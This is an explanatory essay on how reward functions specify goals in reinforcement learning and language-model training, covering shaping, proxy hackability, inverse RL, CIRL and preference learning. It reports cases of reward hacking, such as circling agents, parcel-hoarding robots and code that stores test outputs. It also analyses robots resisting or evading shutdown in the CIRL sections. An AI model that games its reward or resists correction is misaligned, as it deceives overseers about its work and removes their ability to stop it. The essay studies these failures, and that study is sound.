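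Markov rewards require a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. If the same step *t* is added before two possible futures, A and B, the preference for A over B must become γ(*t*) times as strong as it was without *t*, where γ(*t*) lies between 0 and 1. The added step can make the rest of the history matter less, but it can't reverse the preference. For example, if *t* is a ten-minute delay and γ(*t*) = 1, someone facing a fair coin flip between two evenings must be indifferent to which one begins with the delay.

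Their theorem is that a preference meets all five conditions if and only if there are a reward function *r*, a discount γ and a utility function *u* that represents the preference, such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every step *t* and history *h*. This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount can vary from step to step. Given their reading of its terms, the reward hypothesis is therefore true of goals that meet the five conditions and false of all others.

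Bowling and colleagues extend the result to the preferences of a designer rather than the agent. The rewards can then depend on things the designer observes but the agent can't. For example, an owner can deduct points for a broken vase even if the robot can't detect vases.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Abel and colleagues had already found specific tasks that Markov rewards can't capture. They considered tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. A ranking of trajectories can express a task such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a halfway point within twenty. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express in some environment. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction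 is acceptable.

Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. For instance, suppose a robot passes through a bedroom and then a kitchen and can leave the lamp in each room on or off. The owner wants exactly one lamp on. A Markov reward that sees only the current room and action consists of four numbers:

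| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | b₁ | b₀ |
| Kitchen | k₁ | k₀ |

The acceptable policies earn b₁ + k₀ and b₀ + k₁. The unacceptable ones, with both lamps on or both off, earn b₁ + k₁ and b₀ + k₀. Each pair adds up to b₁ + b₀ + k₁ + k₀, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are. Discounting the kitchen rewards doesn't help, because it multiplies them by the same factor in all four policies.

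In Bowling and colleagues' terms, this task violates the fifth condition because what the robot did in the bedroom reverses the preference about the kitchen. A Markov reward can easily express the task if the state in the kitchen also includes a memory of whether the bedroom lamp is on. Another of the 2021 counterexamples requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues dismiss it because two policies that differ only in that state produce identical histories, which leaves no grounds for preferring one to the other.

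Another limitation, which *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out, is that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. If this mixture is optimal, then each of the three moves is optimal too, so playing rock every time is also optimal.

Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the proportion without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. We can't infer from this how often a designer would run into the problem, because the tasks people want are not random sets of policies.

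Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward if one exists and reports failure otherwise. The algorithm needs a complete description of the environment. They also show that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. This could be a more serious obstacle for a company whose robots will work in houses it has never seen.

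### Should goals meet the conditions?

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, accept Bowling and colleagues' theorem but doubt that every reasonable goal meets its conditions. They question completeness because some values may not be comparable. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether abstract virtues such as happiness and justice can be compared. Even a walk on the beach and a breakfast may have no common measure. A designer might have no view on how many clean rooms a broken vase is worth, but a reward function that covers both has to set a number.

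One objection to the independence axiom comes from a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people would take $1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them would also take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second implies the opposite, so no utility function fits both choices.

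Utility functions still allow for caution. Someone who values a second million less than the first will turn down many gambles while meeting all four conditions. Independence excludes giving extra weight to certainty itself. One could call the Allais choices a mistake, and Bowling and colleagues make a related point when they separate people's goals from their often irrational behaviour.

Hard limits are a better counterexample, because engineers often use them and don't usually consider them mistakes. Suppose a taxi company wants to make as many trips as possible while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. Plan A makes 5 trips on 10 units. Plan B makes 8 trips on 14 units, which is over the limit, so the company prefers A. Now suppose the company flips a coin each morning and leaves the taxi parked, using no energy, if it lands tails. Plan A then averages 2.5 trips on 5 units,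 and plan B averages 4 trips on 7 units. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers B. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example of the same kind and conclude that such goals can fall outside the reward hypothesis.

In *Three Dogmas*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask designers to recognize what they give up when they write a reward function. They don't recommend abandoning rewards, but they want researchers to consider other ways to describe goals, such as constraints and logical formulas.

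### Bonuses for progress

Some goals are easy to write exactly. For chess, Van Roy's *Reward Learning* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for every other position, ignoring draws. This describes the goal correctly, but a beginner gets no information from it until the end of a game. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice known as *reward shaping*. The reward function then has to both define the task and help the agent learn it.

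Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, borrowed the idea of shaping from behavioural psychology to train an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a particular place. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) recount in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that the agent received rewards for moving closer to the goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting rewards without reaching it.

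A three-state example shows why. The agent starts at A, which is next to B, and B is next to the goal G, where the task ends. Reaching G gives a reward of 3, every other move gives 0, and the discount is 0.9. Going from A to B to G has a discounted return of 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while moving back and forth between A and B has a return of 0.

Now the designers add a bonus of 1 for every step towards G. Finishing earns the bonus twice:

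1 + 0.9 × (3 + 1) = 4.6

Circling earns it on every second step, forever:

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

Circling is now the better policy. A goal reward of 4 would have made finishing worth 5.5 and prevented this, but a designer can't rely on the goal reward being large enough, because the loop is worth more when the agent gives more weight to the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling is worth about 50, and the goal reward would have to be nearly 49 for finishing to match that.

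An obvious repair is to deduct 1 for every step away from G. This brings the value of circling down to 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − … = 0.53, which is much better but still not zero. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the exact correction. The designers choose a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and add the following bonus for a step from state *s* to state *s′*:

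F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Give B a potential of 1, and A and G a potential of 0. The step from A to B now earns a bonus of 0.9, and leaving B in either direction costs 1. Circling is worth

0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9² × 0.9 + 0.9³ × (−1) + … = 0

and finishing is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 2.7, the same as without any bonus.

| Rewards | Circling | Finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 0 | 2.7 |
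| Bonus of 1 for each approaching step | 5.26 | 4.6 |
| Potential-based bonus | 0 | 2.7 |

The correction works because the potentials of the states the agent passes through cancel in the sum. The agent gains γΦ(B) on arriving at B and loses Φ(B) one step later, when discounting has reduced the loss to the same size. Only the starting state's potential remains, and it is the same for every policy. From B, for instance, finishing and circling are both worth 1 less than without the bonus. The potential at G must be 0 because the task ends there, so no later step could cancel it.

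Potentials can therefore guide the agent without changing which policy is best, even if the designers choose them badly. Bad potentials can still slow learning. Ng and colleagues showed how to build potentials from an estimated distance to the goal or from subgoals, and they traced several well-known bugs in shaping to bonuses that didn't come from a potential. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any other kind of added bonus can make a bad policy optimal in some environment, so such a bonus is safe only if the designers know more about the environment.

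### When is a proxy safe to optimize?

Shaping starts from a correct reward function and adds to it. More often, designers don't have a correct one, and the reward they write is only a proxy for what they want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set out to define when such a proxy could lead an agent astray. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The pair of reward functions is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

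J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π would raise the proxy return and lower the true return. If no such policies exist, the pair of reward functions is unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. Suppose the proxy leaves out the kitchen and gives 1 each for the other two rooms. This proxy is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. But if the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although cleaning those two is truly worth twice as much.

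Rounding can cause the same problem. A proxy that gives 1 per room is unhackable if the true values are 1 and 1.5 for two of the rooms and 2 for the kitchen. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy becomes hackable, because cleaning the kitchen alone is worth more than cleaning the other two rooms (2.5), but the proxy gives it a lower score.

Even the proxy that left out only the kitchen is hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else scores 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The first robot therefore scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

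Skalse and colleagues prove that hackable proxies are almost unavoidable. If the agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same return. The exception is when the true reward itself gives every policy the same return, in which case no proxy can do any harm. This is because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these frequencies. If two reward functions' directions differ even slightly, some small change in behaviour raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

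Limiting the agent to policies with near-optimal proxy return, or to nearly deterministic policies, doesn't help, because both sets still leave room for small changes in every direction.

Skalse and colleagues show that if the agent has only finitely many policies, for example because it can't randomize, every reward function does have an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction by requiring that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on a single line. However, to check that a particular proxy is unhackable, a designer would need to know how the true reward ranks the policies, and designers usually use a proxy because nobody has written the true reward down.

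The 2026 paper also defines a similar failure for agents that plan using a model of their environment. Even if the reward function is perfect, an agent with an inaccurate model can rank two policies in the wrong order. This failure is also essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies, and the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy for a finite set don't guarantee a safe model.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A hackable proxy is one that makes hacking possible, even if it is unlikely, and a single pair of misranked policies is enough, however unlikely the agent is to find them. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable because it doesn't reward solving climate change, even though the robot was never going to do that while learning to wash dishes. The theorem shows that improvements in the proxy aren't guaranteed to be safe, but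 not that training on an imperfect proxy usually ends badly. Skalse and colleagues recommend testing the trained policy before anyone relies on it, since a high score on the proxy doesn't guarantee that the policy is safe.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to what engineers worry about. It starts from a base policy, such as the one the designers already use, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that policy leads to. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states that, under this definition, the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true return than the base policy.

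Suppose the base policy cleans each of the three rooms with probability 0.5, for a true return of 1.5. A robot that maximizes the attic-only proxy by cleaning only the attic has a true return of 1, so this counts as hacking. If the base policy instead cleaned each room with probability 0.3, its true return would be 0.9, and the same robot would be an improvement. Under the stricter definition, the attic-only proxy is hackable in both cases. The newer definition also suggests penalizing the agent during training for moving too far from the base policy, as a precaution.

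### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Neither definition shows how large an error must be to cause serious harm. Marklund and colleagues give an example in which a very small error leads to the worst possible result. The designers in it make the common mistake of rewarding something that is only useful as a step towards what they want.

Marklund and colleagues use an environment with three states, which a courier robot can illustrate. The robot spends most of its time waiting for an order, which gives a reward of 0. At each step, an order arrives with a small probability ε. The robot then picks up the parcel, for a reward of −1, and can either keep holding it, for a reward of −1 per step, or deliver it for a large reward M. After a delivery it goes back to waiting. They judge policies by average reward per step, without discounting.

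Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. An order takes 100 steps to arrive on average, so a full round takes 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the designers mistakenly give the robot M/20, or 5, for each step on which it holds a parcel. Under this proxy, the full round earns 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while holding one parcel forever earns 5 per step. A robot that maximizes the proxy therefore never delivers anything, and its true average is −1 per step, the lowest of any policy.

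Designers can easily make this error if they confuse reward with value. The *value* of a state measures how much reward will follow from it, compared with the average. In this example, the value of holding a parcel is about 97 higher than the value of waiting, because a delivery is one step away, even though the reward for holding it is −1 per step. Suppose the proxy is a mixture of 97% true reward and 3% value. If the value of waiting is set at 0, each step with a parcel earns −0.97 + 0.03 × 97 = 1.94. A full round still earns only about 1 per step, so holding the parcel forever is again the best policy under the proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value in the mixture, however small, has this effect if deliveries are rewarding enough and orders rare enough.

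Using the value function as a potential would not have changed the optimal policies. A potential-based bonus rewards the change in value, so the robot would receive a bonus for picking up the parcel but nothing for continuing to hold it. The mistake is to reward the robot for being in a promising state instead of for getting there. Marklund and colleagues mention that the optimal policies also stay the same under a proxy that scores each action by how much worse it is than the best available one, though a learned approximation of that proxy did poorly in experiments.

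An environment is vulnerable to this mistake when the agent can't return often to states with high reward but can easily stay in or revisit a state with high value and low reward. The bicycle task meets both conditions, since the agent can arrive at the goal only once but can approach it any number of times. Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for the three-state example, and they doubt that real reward functions are ever exact mixtures of reward and value.

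They do expect the same confusion in reward functions that a program learns from human choices, because people often choose things for what they lead to. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion, such as hand-washing, for a minute at first and then for longer. A reward function learned from choices between therapy transcripts might give credit for each short success. The AI therapist could then get the most reward by setting one-minute exercises indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming.

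## Inferring a goal from what people do and prefer

Few people could write a reward function for scrambling an egg, but most can demonstrate the task to a robot or say which of the robot's two attempts was better. Designers can collect such demonstrations and judgements and have a program estimate a reward function from them, which then serves as the specified objective. This objective can still differ from the intended goal, partly because the estimate depends on assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to what they want.

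### Working backwards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* reverses the usual problem of finding a good policy for a given reward function. It starts with a policy and searches for a reward function that would make it optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that a reward function qualifies exactly when, in every state, the observed action leads to at least as high an expected return as any other action would.

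Many reward functions pass this test. Suppose a woman walks from her bedroom through the hall to the kitchen every morning. A reward of 1 for being in the kitchen explains this, and so does a reward of 100. A reward of 0 everywhere also explains it, as it would any behaviour. Adding any potential-based bonus to one of these functions produces another that fits.

Ng and Russell therefore needed another rule for choosing among the candidate rewards. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they treated the choice as an optimization problem, in which the reward must make the observed policy optimal and also score well on other properties, such as the margin by which that policy beats the alternatives. Preferring a large margin rules out the zero reward, under which every policy does equally well. But this preference is a convention, and the woman's walks provide no evidence for it.

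More observations can remove some of the ambiguity. If somebody moves the coffee machine to the hall and the woman starts stopping there, she probably wasn't walking to the kitchen for its own sake. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents whose choices are partly random in a particular way. They prove that observing such an agent in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can be enough to recover its reward up to a constant.

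### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

All this assumes that the demonstrator is good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, a rule (rational or not) that turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer has to infer both from the behaviour alone.

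Consider a man who says he is on a diet and eats cake every evening. Each row of the table predicts exactly this.

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To lose weight | Sensibly, except that he gives in to temptation |
| To eat cake every evening | Perfectly rationally |
| Nothing | By a fixed habit of eating cake |
| Never to eat cake | By always picking the worst option for his goal |

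Armstrong and Mindermann point out that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. This is because a planner can ignore the reward function and output the behaviour regardless. Watching a person for longer or in other situations doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer can predict everything the person will do.

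Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation of their data, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The explanations in the last three rows require little more than a description of the man's behaviour plus a few lines of code. The one in the second row, for instance, can use a reward of 1 for whatever the man actually does and 0 for anything else. The explanation in the first row has to specify how strong his temptations are and when he gives in to them. Describing real biases takes a lot of such detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

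We also can't use simplicity to determine whether a person wants an outcome or wants to avoid it. If we reverse both the reward function and the planner, the predictions stay the same and the program is only slightly longer. A system that used the reversed reward function as its goal would work against everything the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any reasonable programming language, the odd explanations are close to the simplest possible. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much more complex, arguing from psychology and from the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. They conclude that a program needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People manage to read each other's wishes, so they must share some of these assumptions.

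Engineers commonly assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. This works if mistakes are random, but the man makes the same mistake every evening. After 300 evenings, a program built on this assumption will assign a probability close to 1 to his wanting cake more than he wants to lose weight. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the true relation between preferences and behaviour is very complex, so any model of it is likely to be wrong somewhere.

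### Keeping the agent uncertain

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two further problems with having robots watch people and copy their goals. The first is that a robot that sees its owner wants coffee in the morning shouldn't start wanting coffee for itself. The second is that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it, because the learner never sees steps that weren't needed that time, such as finding the spare filters.

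The alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and θ, a number or list of numbers that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches what the human does. Its objective throughout is to maximize the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

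One of their examples shows why the human should sometimes act to teach the robot rather than to get the most value from her own work. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects her to work this way learns only that θ is below 0.5. If all values were equally likely beforehand, its average estimate is now 0.25, and it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

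Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that inferred rewards on a grid from a demonstrated path. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, paths designed to teach led to better results than paths that simply collected the most reward.

In 2017 some of the same researchers applied the idea to switching a machine off. Suppose a vacuum robot calculates a 60% chance that starting now is worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, perhaps because a baby is asleep. Starting now has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If it waits, and its owner switches it off exactly when vacuuming would be a mistake, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. So a robot that is uncertain about its goal has a reason not to disable its off switch.

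### What happens when the uncertainty runs out

The main objection comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts how MIRI aimed it at Russell's research centre in Berkeley. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that the robot could instead avoid being switched off, study its owner until it knows what she wants, and then act on its own.

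Suppose the owner uses the switch wrongly one time in ten. Waiting for her is now worth 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 1 = 5, while a robot that has learned her wishes perfectly can still get 6. Once it has learned all it can, it no longer has a reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it may have a reason to resist being switched off today.

As Arbital accepts, the robot's independence does no harm if it ends up with the right goal, and in this example the owner is better off. The danger is that the designers' starting probabilities leave out the right goal, in which case no amount of evidence will lead the robot to it. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. It would take advice about the colour but not about whether to make paperclips.

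Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an AI system that can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. Carey also assumes that one time in ten a programming error reverses a sign, so that the system calculates the bad outcome as +54. It then takes the risky option and ignores an order to shut down, because continuing appears so valuable. This happens in 5% of all cases and lowers the average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the system can gain in the other 95%.

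If the programmers instead hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the human can get an average of 0.9. But if the faulty system can also choose a route on which the shutdown button isn't available, it takes that route and the losses return. The example shows that uncertainty about θ doesn't protect against mistakes in the formula that contains θ, which is when people most need a working off switch. The error rate is invented, so the example doesn't show how likely such failures are.

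Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) note in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that, in general, nobody can compute the best strategy for such a game while it is being played. They identify a class of games that a program can solve exactly and test their method on a simple block-building task. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses a larger test, in which an assistant helps a person build a structure in the video game Minecraft without knowing beforehand what it should look like. Training such an assistant also requires a model of how people respond to its actions, which brings back the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

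### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models mostly took a simpler route and asked people which of two results they preferred. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this practical for neural networks. Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and people compare pairs of short video clips of its behaviour.
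2. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to give higher scores to the clips people chose.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent's policy, using the reward model's scores as rewards.

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives clip A a total score of r_A and clip B a total score of r_B, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is

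P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores predict an even split. A difference of 1 in A's favor predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 predicts 88%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

To fit the model, the training program adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty, where the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. When A scores 1 higher than B, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. If three people in four choose A, the best-fitting difference is log 3, or about 1.1. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people sometimes slip even when the right choice is obvious.

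Comparisons show which result people prefer but not how much they care. The formula estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose. If every rater prefers the slightly tidier of two answers but only three in four notice a dangerous error, the fitted difference can be larger for the tidiness than for the error. Measuring importance by consistency is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

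Christiano and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and Atari video games, hiding the real score from the agent. With 700 human comparisons per task, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The agent never learned to beat the first level of Qbert from human choices, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, it did better than the standard algorithm they tested it against, because raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.

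The method could also teach behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, and each benchmark result with human raters comes from a single training run, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the general finding.

The most informative failure came in a test where a program with access to the real score, rather than a person, made all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, where a player scores by getting a ball past the opponent, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and rallied endlessly. The comparisons covered only a beginner's play, so the reward model had little information about the situations a better player reached. Christiano and colleagues concluded that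 people need to keep giving feedback as the agent improves.

### How much optimization a reward model can take

The theorem on hackable proxies shows that training on an imperfect score can make the true result worse, but not when that will happen. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when it happens in language models. Because human judgements were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of a human. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

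They optimized the proxy score with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged, has it write n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

To describe the curves, they measured how far the optimized policy π had moved from the original one, π₀:

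d = √KL, where KL = E_π[log π(answer) − log π₀(answer)].

KL is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy favours answers that the old one would rarely have given. For best-of-n sampling it is about 5.9 when n is 1,000. The gold scores fitted these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimization lowers it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

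Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so developers could optimize against them for longer. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies hardly did better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimize more than one with 1.2 billion, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra words no longer help. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average on the gold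 model. Selecting for the proxy would still raise the gold score, but half as fast.

In these experiments, penalizing the policy for moving away from the original one did no more than stopping training early would have, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also calculated that periodically retraining the reward model on new comparisons should help, but they didn't test this idea.

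The study leaves out any difference between the gold model and what people want. Human raters introduce a second gap, between what they choose and what they intend. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that only appeared to grasp a ball.

Later methods can skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall with these methods in 2024. Removing the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. The 2026 paper also notes that earlier research usually took the proxy as given, without examining how far a policy can safely move on a particular set of preference data.

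### How goals reach language models in 2026

A developer first trains a language model to predict text and then to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning comes next, and its rewards can come from several sources. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list of dates.

When a goal is inferred from human preferences, the raters set the standard, guided by the company's instructions. They may choose the reply with the clearer explanation and miss a bug. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, looked for such preferences in reward models at OpenAI. They trained a language model to write scoring guides, or *rubrics*. A second model judged answers by each rubric, and they rewarded the first model when those judgments agreed with the reward model's choices.

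One reward model was trained on judgements from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. A top-scoring rubric for it put relevance and concrete results ahead of accuracy and described usable content as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured a confident tone and replies that accepted the user's premise. The rubric for a second reward model, trained on judgements from experts who knew the company's policies better, put more weight on accuracy and on following instructions. The two groups also judged different prompts and answers, so differences in taste don't fully explain the contrast. In a separate test on web pages, a reward model gave a higher score to a page with a better layout even though its buttons didn't work.

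These rubrics are only approximations. Those for the ordinary users agreed with their reward model on about 76% of pairs. Sodhi and colleagues also haven't shown that editing a rubric and training on it would remove the unwanted habits.

With AI preferences, another language model replaces the human rater. The standard then comes from this judge's training and from the prompt describing what to look for. A developer can collect far more comparisons this way, but the judge may miss the same bugs as the model it is judging, especially if the two were trained on similar data. Gao and colleagues' gold model was an AI rater of this kind, and optimizing against imperfect copies of it still went wrong.

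Developers can also write the rubric themselves and have a judge apply it. This makes the standard readable and easy to change, but Sodhi and colleagues note that developers check such rubrics against only a small set of human preferences. The weights also matter. One rubric their method produced partway through training gave accuracy a weight of 20%, so a reply that was wrong but otherwise perfect could in principle score 80%. Later rubrics dropped most of the explicit weights and agreed better with the reward model, but left more to the judge. For the date-sorting program, a rubric might award a point for explaining how the program treats invalid dates. A judge that doesn't run the code may give that point to a false explanation.

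Automatic checks don't judge style. A program rewards a mathematical answer if it matches a key, or code if it passes a set of tests. Whoever writes the key or the tests sets the standard. Unlike a reward model, such a check doesn't rely on predicting what people would prefer, but it covers only what its author thought to test. If code meant to sort dates is tested on only three lists, it can pass by storing the three correct outputs instead of sorting. A mathematical answer can also be right by luck or despite faulty reasoning, and many requests, such as for advice about a quarrel, have no answer key.

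Written principles describe how a model should behave across many situations, for example by being honest about what it hasn't checked. The company that writes them sets the standard, and anyone who can read them can compare them with what the company says it wants. Principles don't produce rewards by themselves. Raters, AI judges or people who write example answers have to apply them and decide what to do when two conflict. If a model truthfully says it hasn't tested the code, one judge may reward the honesty and another may mark the reply down as unhelpful. The model learns from those decisions, including ones the company would have rejected.

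## What theory predicts a rewarded learner will pursue

Rewards can come from raters, AI judges, test suites or sensors, but the rewards alone don't determine what the trained system will pursue. Some researchers expect a capable learner to pursue reward itself. Others think reward shapes what a learner does and values without becoming one of those values. Some also worry that training could produce a system that plans towards an objective of its own. A more recent proposal treats reward as one of several goals that all help a system get through training. These predictions share a premise and overlap more than their supporters' arguments suggest.

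### Same behaviour, same reward

If the dock is beside the front door in every training house, a vacuum robot that heads for the dock earns the same rewards as one that heads for the front door. A robot that works out what triggers the reward and does that also earns the same rewards. Researchers found the same ambiguity in a video game where the coin was always at the end of the level.

In the policy-gradient update, the return depends only on what the robot did, so it is the same for all three robots. But the gradient also depends on each network's parameters, so the networks may still change in different ways. Which goal a robot ends up with must therefore depend on something other than reward, such as the network's structure, its starting parameters or what it learned earlier.

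Designers can break some of these ties by varying the houses. Suppose docking earns 1, and in one house in a hundred the dock is in the kitchen. A robot that goes to the front door averages 0.99 and one that goes to the dock averages 1, so training slightly favours going to the dock.

No such house can lower the reward-seeking robot's average. As long as the rewards are correct, it goes to the dock and averages 1, just as the dock robot does. But if in another one house in a hundred the dock is unplugged and bumping into a metal radiator sets off the reward instead, the reward-seeker still averages 1 and the dock robot drops to 0.99. The two robots' scores therefore differ only when rewards are mistaken, and then the reward-seeker does better. I think most engineers would find this uncomfortable, but it only compares robots that already have their goals, so it doesn't show that training would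 produce a reward-seeker.

### Agents that maximize reward by definition

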